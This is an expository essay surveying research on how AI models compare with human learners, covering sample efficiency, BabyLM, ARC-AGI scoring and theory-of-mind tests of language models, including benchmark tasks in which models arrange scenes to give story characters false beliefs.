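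A system can predict well without having found the underlying rules. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers used it to work out the forces between them, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample to another. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* draws on Vafa's work to argue that condensing data into a portable explanation is, for now, a human job. Serre and Pavlick likewise warn in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) that predictive success doesn't guarantee scientific understanding. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), they suggest that brains and models most likely share some mechanisms.

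A reader commenting on Lampinen's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* proposes a stricter test than prediction, which is whether a model with a high Brain-Score also shows the known peculiarities of human vision. People see fine detail and colour in only about two degrees of the visual field, fill in their blind spots without noticing, and miss large changes in a scene. Testing for these peculiarities would help show whether a network sees as people do, though an engineer might prefer to leave most of them out.

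Brunton's concern about the body comes from her work with flies. She and her colleagues argue that animal intelligence emerges from the interaction of nervous system and body, so a model of the brain alone leaves out part of the mechanism. If they are right, a network could match every recording from a visual area and still not do what the animal does with that activity, such as move its eyes to get a better view.

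Models trained on brain recordings are poor evidence for convergence because they learn their likeness to the brain from those recordings. The pretrained networks inside TRIBE v2 are more informative. Meta trained them on video, sound and text, without brain recordings, yet their activity was useful for predicting brain activity.

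## Learning as children learn

Even when a network's activity resembles a brain's, the network has had a very different education. By the age of five, children process grammar much as adults do, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures for their models, but DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words:

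11,000,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 220,000.

At the rate children hear words, it would take over a million years to hear that many. Estimates of that rate vary several-fold, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Children have far better sample efficiency, meaning they need much less experience to reach a given skill.

### What counts as experience

Children take in more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about a byte a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. But one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of those bytes add little information. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain why 50 million words are enough.

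Evolution is harder to account for, because some of what looks like fast learning may be inherited. But the genome limits how much a child can inherit. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which is less than 800 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion weights, which take up over 800 times as much space at one byte per weight. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like a trained set of weights. Children can inherit rules for wiring and learning, and a few useful preferences, but they have to learn every word of English.

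Some researchers compare pretraining to evolution, since both happen before the individual starts learning. A reader commenting on Lampinen's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* rejects the comparison, and takes how much text models need as a sign that they lack biases people are born with. The size of the genome supports rejecting the comparison, because evolution can store very few facts in it, while pretraining stores a great many.

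A five-year-old learns so fast partly because of what evolution has provided. An engineer who can't copy that inheritance needs a substitute, and pretraining is the one that has worked so far. It is expensive, but a company pays for it once and can then copy the weights.

### What Lake and his colleagues thought was missing

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn quickly because they have the right kind of knowledge early on. Infants have some intuitive physics, such as expecting solid objects not to vanish or pass through each other, and some intuitive psychology, such as expecting people to have goals. As they grow, they build causal models, which they use to predict what would happen if they changed something, as well as which things tend to occur together. Lake and his co-authors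 took no position on how much of this is innate, but they argued that a machine without it would not learn as people do.

One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's Atari program had practised for 924 hours of game time and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Ullman watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes and matched the professional within about 20 minutes of play. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while the program would have needed retraining.

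The case for models of the world has held up fairly well. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves and uses those predictions to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median result across 26 Atari games was slightly better than the human one. It did this without built-in intuitive physics, but it still did far worse than people at Frostbite.

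Machines can also learn some intuitive physics from video. Quentin Garrido, LeCun and others reported in 2025 on a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of videos. They showed it possible and impossible events, such as an object disappearing behind a screen, and found that its prediction errors were larger for the impossible ones. A version trained on a week of video did better than chance, so engineers may not have to build this knowledge in.

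Language models now explain causes and write working programs, though their designers didn't deliberately start from anything on Lake and his co-authors' list. This counts against treating the list as a set of requirements for general ability, but it doesn't refute their argument, which was about learning from little experience.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think the amount of data is only part of the difference between children and language models. A child decides what to look at, and when to watch or try something. Engineers make these decisions for a language model. They collect the text, choose the loss, and decide when to switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Once the model is in use, its weights stop changing, though it can still use what it reads in a conversation.

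The proposed architecture would move the engineers' decisions into the machine. System A learns by observing, as infants do before they can act much. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Pretraining is also System A learning, since it adjusts a model to predict data that somebody has supplied. System A can't choose what to observe next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

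System B learns by acting, as children do when they learn to walk. They start by rolling and crawling rather than by imitating adults. Reinforcement learning, which belongs to System B, can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear reward.

Each system can make up for the other's weakness. System A gives System B a simplified picture of the world and predictions about what each action will do, so System B doesn't have to try everything. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a curiosity reward that sends the learner towards what it can't yet predict. System B collects better data for System A, for example by turning the head to see behind an object.

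System M, for "meta-control", switches between them. It doesn't process images or movements itself. It monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and pain, and opens or closes the connections between the other systems and a memory of past episodes. A toddler who sees another child spin a toy might learn from it as follows:

1. System M registers another person and a surprising event, and directs the scene to System A, which learns what the toy does.
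2. System M lets System B try. The toddler can't copy the other child's muscle commands, because she sees only the result, so System B has to find movements that have the same effect.
3. Her failed attempts give System A information that watching did not provide.
4. While she sleeps, System M disconnects her eyes and muscles and replays the attempts from memory.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M's rules should be fixed from birth. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but they think a fixed system could handle that by directing attention to a teacher.

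The three systems depend on each other, so it is unclear how any of them could get started. Dupoux and colleagues suggest using simulated evolution. A set of numbers φ, which acts as a genome, specifies Systems A, B and M at birth. Systems A and B then learn throughout a simulated life, after which an outer process scores the whole life and adjusts φ. Since each life provides only one score, Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. If each took as much computation as a child's first five years, Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second would give about 1.6×10^23 operations per life. A million such lives would take over 300 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The lives could be much simpler than a child's, and Dupoux and colleagues recommend starting with easy environments, but the amount of computation involved explains why nobody has done this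 at scale.

They report no experiment with the full architecture. Their evidence is that children and animals switch between ways of learning, and that AI researchers have built some of the parts. MuZero, for instance, plays games by planning with a learned model, and other programs choose which memories to replay based on how surprising they were. System M exists as a single controller only in what they call a "blueprint", and they think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

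The argument describes what current systems lack better than it shows that the missing ability has to work like a child's. If an AI system could do the engineers' job of choosing data and retraining models, learning would no longer depend on people, even if nothing inside the learner resembled System M.

### Language models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of 100 million words includes 29 million words of conversation with children and 26 million from children's stories, with film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles making up most of the rest. A model may go through its text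 ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

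Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first. Children seldom get this wrong, but networks trained on conversations with children tend to follow word order instead of sentence structure. GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, scored 65% on a set of such constructions after training on 10 million words and barely beat chance at forming questions. Increasing the text to 50 million words didn't help with questions.

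Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky argue that children hear too little evidence to work out rules like this one, and so must be born with some constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small language models have neither refuted nor confirmed this argument. Wilcox (2025) is more positive about the first BabyLM round, which showed that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though the model did not learn them in a way that a child plausibly could.

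Training language models on more childlike text has had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents roughly do, doesn't reliably help either. Methods that choose or weight the training material by the model's progress have worked better, which somewhat supports Dupoux and colleagues' view that learners should select their own data.

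Bazin and colleagues infer that language models and children compute differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's input. That is plausible, but BLiMP may also be the wrong test for that benefit. Talk with children is usually about things in front of them, and may teach them more about what words refer to than about grammar.

The 2025 round also scored human-likeness separately from performance on language tasks. The human-likeness tests checked, for example, whether the same words were difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learned words in the same order as children. The two kinds of scores diverged widely in the 10-million-word track.

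| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| AMLM-Hard | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| MoEP | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 19.8 |

The first two models are variants of one design and perform almost equally well on language tasks, but one is far more human-like than the other. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 on language tasks, while the winning new entry scored 58.4.

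*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a 2026 track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) beat that track's baseline by 11 points, using a larger model that processes individual characters and text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The model met the word limit, but the large language model that prepared its text was trained on far more words than any child encounters. In the 10-million-word track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% on BLiMP for a model with a tenth as many weights as the GPT-2 baseline, which scored 65.2%, though the baseline was still slightly ahead overall in July.

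Knowledge of the world has improved much less than grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) claims the 100-million-word track's highest score on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about things like physical and social relations. That score was 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models trained on about as much language as a child hears also can't learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research finding that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times what a five-year-old has heard. Large models can learn some things quickly, but only after a great deal of slow learning.

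### Bodies and pictures

Children may know more about the world than these models because they live in it. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from Felix Hill's experiment, in which agents learned language better in a 3D world than in a flat 2D one or from still images. But Hill's team traced part of the advantage to the agent's point of view. An agent that moves sees an object from many angles and distances, which makes it easier to separate from its surroundings. A varied enough collection of videos might provide some of the same benefit without a body.

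Lampinen, who worked on the experiment, writes with disappointment in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that grounding or embodiment in themselves improve language models on tests that use only language. BabyLM's results with pictures are consistent with that. The two baseline models trained on captioned images as well as text scored 54.7 and 55.8 on language tasks, while GPT-2, trained on text alone, scored 55.4. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different text, and the organisers suspect that the way they supplied the images held back the two models that used them.

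Pictures can help when the task is to learn what words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects. However, the camera recorded what the child turned to look at, so the child had already done some of the selecting that Dupoux and colleagues assign to Systems B and M.

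For language and reasoning alone, then, the evidence that AGI needs a body is weak.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to compare learners with different backgrounds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. A high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of this efficiency, because developers can achieve it with enough training data.

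Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. Chollet tried to restrict them to what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, goals, numbers and shapes that infants are thought to have at birth or acquire very early.

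In the 2024 competition, which limited computing power, the winning program scored 55.5% on the first version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98%. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep back for testing.

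The score depends on how many actions a player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the system's count a on each level with a human baseline h, taken from people who were new to the game:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If people need 20 actions to finish a level and the system needs 40, the system scores 25% on that level. If it needs 200, it scores 1%, so a program that tries everything until something works will score close to zero even if it wins. The score for a game is an average that gives later levels more weight, and it can't exceed 100%. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system that matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third scores (1×100 + 2×25 + 3×0)/6 = 25%.

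When the benchmark came out, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and which the foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. Much of the result depended on how engineers had arranged the model's memory, which is one of the jobs Dupoux and colleagues want the learner to do for itself.

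*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, is too generous to models when it equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The score starts counting at the first move, so it leaves out a model's training on trillions of words and on any similar games its developers used. People also bring years of experience to the games, but not 220,000 childhoods' worth. The score doesn't count thinking either, so a model can write pages of reasoning before each move or test its guesses in code. The system in *Schema* builds a program that models how the game works, which is similar in spirit to the causal models Lake and his co-authors wanted, but few people playing a game for the first time would write such a program.

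Astra's results show that a machine can work out an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, but not that it learns the game in the same way. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about human comparisons in general. Even a system that takes the same sequence of actions as a person may have formed different concepts or tested different guesses.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about objects. Ladders, for example, no longer looked like ladders, and enemies no longer looked dangerous. The game worked as before, but people took more than 20 minutes to finish it instead of about two. Most of the changes hardly affected a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, because it had never used knowledge about objects. A similar experiment could test whether Astra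 relies on the same core knowledge as people. If it does, it should slow down on the same versions of a game as they do.

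## Theory of mind

Besides intuitive physics, Lake and his co-authors wanted machines to have some intuitive psychology. Psychologists call the adult form theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use that understanding. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They wrote that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and assuming they exist helps to predict behaviour.

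Premack and Woodruff had a chimpanzee named Sarah watch films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between photographs and usually picked the one that showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the person wanted. But she might have been choosing what she would have done herself. Several philosophers who commented on the paper proposed a better test, in which someone acts on a belief that the subject knows is false.

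### False-belief tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this proposal into an experiment for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version two years later. A child watches a story about two dolls:

1. Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble.

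The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble to the box. A child who ignores what Sally believes will say the box, because that is where the marble is. If Anne had left the marble alone, that child would also have said the basket, so the test works only because Sally's belief is false. Most children pass from about the age of four.

Failing is harder to interpret. People who know the truth struggle to judge what a less informed person thinks, a bias called the curse of knowledge. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites research in which three-year-olds did much better once the experimenters removed this obstacle. Some children who fail may therefore understand beliefs but have trouble setting their own knowledge aside.

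### Inferring a belief from an action

Sally's belief follows from what she saw. In everyday life people often have to work in the other direction, from what someone does to what she believes. The Bayesian account describes this as a calculation. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls it the mainstream way of handling uncertainty about other minds. It assumes that people plan, choosing actions that make sense given their beliefs and goals. An observer who knows how likely each belief is to produce each action can reason backwards, which is why researchers also call the method inverse planning:

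P(b | a) = P(a | b) P(b) / Σ P(a | b′) P(b′).

Here a is the action, b is a belief that might explain it, and the sum covers every belief b′ the person might hold.

Suppose Ann wants milk, and is as likely as not to believe that it is in the fridge. She will open the fridge with probability 0.9 if she believes this and 0.1 if she doesn't. When she opens it, the probability that she believes the milk is there rises from 0.5 to

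(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The calculation does not depend on where the milk is, so it works equally well if Ann is mistaken. The result also predicts what she will do next. If the phone rings before she can look inside, she will open the fridge again afterwards with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

It is harder to infer what someone believes from what they do when their goal is uncertain. Suppose Ann is equally likely to want milk or juice, and she knows the juice is in the fridge. She opens the fridge with probability 0.9 if she thinks the drink she wants is inside, and 0.1 if she doesn't. Overall, she is then 90% likely to open it if she thinks the milk is there and 50% likely if she doesn't. If an observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to hold or not hold that belief, seeing her open the fridge raises its probability from 0.5 to only 0.9/(0.9 +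 0.5), or about 0.64.

In 2017 Chris Baker and colleagues tested such a model against people's judgements. Participants watched animations of a student walking around looking for a food truck, and judged which truck he preferred and where he thought each one was. The model's inferences were close to theirs. This shows that people's judgements often roughly match the formula's results, but not that people calculate anything. Cuzzolin describes a rival theory, in which people imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would do.

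The calculation also grows quickly when people think about each other's thoughts. If Ann, Bob and Carol might each hold any one of ten beliefs, an observer has 1,000 combinations to consider, and more if the observer also considers what each of them thinks the others believe.

### The first tests of language models

Nobody designed language models to do this calculation, so it was a surprise when they began to pass false-belief tasks. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to a series of models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

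Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In the first story, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label, so she should think the bag contains chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves it to a box. John should think the cat is still in the basket. Ullman's changes made these answers wrong, but GPT-3.5 kept giving them.

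| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
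| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The last error is the hardest to excuse, because Mark moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that people in stories like this look in the wrong place.

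Kosinski had argued that either the models had a theory of mind or the tests that psychologists had used for decades didn't measure it. Ullman rejects both options, arguing that a test that is good evidence about people may be poor evidence about a machine that reaches its answers differently. He also argues that failures should count for more than the average score. For example, a program that correctly multiplies 5 by 5 and 99 other easy pairs, but fails completely on 213 × 261, has probably memorized a table.

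Kosinski made his test stricter in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks now had eight versions, six of them controls in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve a task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again matching six-year-olds. Under this rule, a model with an independent 82% chance of getting each version right would solve only about 20% of the tasks.

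Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that this still left other explanations open, such as learned associations. They recommended the approach of animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations one by one and build a case from many kinds of evidence.

### Comparisons with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, and stories about lies and misunderstandings. The team also wrote new items for the published tests so that the models could not simply repeat answers from their training data. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it.

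In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible, and hopes Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Strachan and colleagues suspected that it was being cautious, so they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every story right.

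Llama 2 had outscored people on the original version, but the correct answer there was always "no", the speaker did not know. The researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know, or in which there was no evidence either way. GPT-4 adjusted its answers much as people did. Llama 2 treated the two new kinds of story alike, and its earlier high score had come largely from a bias toward answering that the speaker did not know.

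Strachan and colleagues also gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. This weakens the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind will find them trivial. Some alterations also test knowledge of the physical world, such as the fact that people can see through clear plastic. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that spelling out such implications removes many of the models' errors. In those cases the models apparently failed to infer what the character could see, rather than what someone who saw it would believe. That explanation doesn't cover GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark.

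### Newer models

The best models now handle simple stories correctly. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a repeat of an experiment that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Someone puts an object in a blue container and leaves, and someone else moves it to a red one. Participants estimate how likely the first person is to look in each container. Adults who know the object is in the red container tend to give that container too high a probability, another example of the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% and the red one 0%.

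GPT-5 may have done better than people here for a reason that Strachan and colleagues suggested when discussing older models. A person has to suppress their own view of the world to work out what Sally believes, but a model with no body and no view of its own may have nothing to suppress. If so, the task is easier for the model, and a perfect score is weaker evidence of its ability than the same score would be of a child's.

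Long chains of thoughts about thoughts are difficult for people too. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested chains such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4, by then an old model, reached the adult level overall and outperformed adults on chains with six levels.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman co-wrote, attributes much of the disagreement over such results to unstated differences over whether models should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. If the standard is behaviour, the more pressing objection is that all these tests consist of questions about characters in a story, while people also have to act on their understanding of others.

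### Foreseeing rock and playing scissors

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A player might correctly predict that her opponent will play rock, and still play scissors and lose. People would rarely do this, because they normally act on what they expect. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab et al., 2024) argues that testers can't assume language models do the same. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it.

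They measured both in an experiment where the opponent made the same move 100 times in a row. A win was worth +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers asked each model to predict the opponent's next move and, in separate prompts, to choose its own. They scored its choices by regret, which is the best possible player's reward minus the model's. A model that wins every round has a regret of 0 per round, and one that plays all three moves equally often has an average regret of 1 per round.

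| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that counts past moves and rewards | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. Choosing evenly at random among the three moves is sensible against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but against someone who always plays rock it forgoes nearly all the available points. The chat version, further trained to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse and played slightly better.

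The gap also appears between knowing what someone believes and predicting what she will do. In SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, a shopper might pick up a sealed can of mouldy crisps. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered about 90% of the questions about such characters' mental states correctly, but predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time. Its accuracy fell to about 15% when it had to judge whether the behaviour was reasonable. Paying for the crisps, for example, is reasonable because the shopper can't know about the mould.

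These were models from 2023 and 2024. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a reversed Sally-Anne task, in which the model had to create the false belief. The model could move people and objects between rooms, and each character knew only what they had witnessed. To make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby, the model can bring both of them into the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava to the lobby. Harder goals combined up to three such beliefs, or concerned what one person believed about another's beliefs. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the characters came to hold the same beliefs, and asked the model questions about it. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

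| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Gemini was best at answering questions and worst at acting. GPT-5 had no such gap, and was the only model to outperform the 40 people who did the acting version, all of whom had first passed two simple practice tasks. In 74 tasks, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but got questions about the equivalent story wrong. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks that involve acting.

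GPT-5's success also varied more than people's when the same kinds of goal were set in different places, such as a hotel or a military base. Someone who understood why the plan worked should do about as well in any setting. The characters went wherever the model sent them, which real people don't always do.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tested persuasion by having players choose which facts to reveal in order to change a listener's decision. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people when it was told what the listener knew and wanted, but worse when it had to find that out first.

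### Whether general intelligence requires it

Cuzzolin cites the view that theory of mind is a core component of AGI. This is true by definition in some accounts, such as that of Burnell and colleagues, who count social cognition among their ten faculties. A more informative question is whether a system without theory of mind could still do everything else.

Machines have done a good deal of mathematics and science without theory of mind. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins and AlphaProof writes proofs that software checks, so neither has to reason about anyone's beliefs. Even competition doesn't always require a model of the opponent's mind. AlphaGo Zero played Go, in which both players see the whole board, so neither could be misinformed about the position. Poker players hide information from each other, but in 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player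 poker with a strategy it had developed mainly through self-play, without adapting to its opponents' habits.

Gurney makes a similar point about social behaviour. In simulations, simple programs that follow a few fixed rules and evolve together come to cooperate and fight, although nobody would say they have a theory of mind. In other simulations he cites, reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler settings, where it took more effort than it was worth.

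GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics are weaker evidence on this question than AlphaFold's results, because language models that can solve research problems can generally also pass false-belief tasks, and the two abilities may have a common basis. To find out, researchers would have to disable one ability and check whether the model kept the other.

Studies of people suggest that theory of mind can be partly separate from general intelligence. In Baron-Cohen's 1985 experiment, 16 of 20 autistic children failed the Sally-Anne false-belief task, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although the autistic children had higher mental ages on standard tests. Many autistic people pass such tasks, and psychologists dispute the idea that autism is a lack of theory of mind. But the experiment shows that a false-belief task does not measure only general ability.

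Theory of mind is therefore not necessary for superhuman performance in fields where experiments or proof checkers can verify answers. A system without it would still fall short of AGI in the usual sense, because much of human thought concerns other people. For example, it could not teach a confused student without working out what the student had misunderstood.

### A by-product of human text

Kosinski's title proposed that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously. *Making sense of transformer success* explains why this might happen. Human writing is full of verbs such as "think", "believe" and "want", and a model can't predict or produce sentences containing them very well unless it tracks who knows what. In a detective novel, the next line of dialogue may depend on whether the butler has heard about the murder.

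Some evidence from inside the models supports this. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues found they could read different characters' beliefs from a language model's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed considerably, so it evidently relied partly on its representations of those beliefs.

Language seems to matter for people as well. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up while a new sign language was still forming and had few signs for mental states. These adults did worse on a false-belief task than younger signers, whose language had more such signs, but improved when they later learned the signs. Language can't be the only factor, though. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly believed an object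 to be, and apes have no text to learn from. Sean Trott and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3's responses were sensitive to what characters knew, but less so than people's, although it had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The claim is more plausible for GPT-3 than for the models that now do best. GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, but later models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their progress is not purely a by-product of predicting text. Reinforcement learning could improve their theory of mind as much as it improved their mathematics only if there were a way to check the answers.

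For simple stories, a program can supply the correct answers about what each character believes. Slater and colleagues built their test on ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and tracks each character's beliefs by recording what that character has witnessed. Such a program could provide rewards for millions of practice stories. This works because the characters believe exactly what they see and are told. Real people misremember, suspect each other of lying, and believe things because they want to. No program has the correct answers for real people, so machines will probably depend on human evidence for longer in theory of mind than in mathematics.

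Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind requires lifelong learning and that any approach that learns once and then stops is bound to fail. Models with fixed weights do very well on theory of mind tests that use written stories, which counts against the general claim. The claim is more convincing for understanding particular people, because pretraining can teach a model how embarrassed people usually behave but not how a specific person does.

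### Work with people and work without them

Theory of mind clearly matters for work with people, since it predicts how well groups perform and designers want it in AI teammates. Even if AlphaFold doesn't need it, theory of mind matters beyond work with people in at least two ways.

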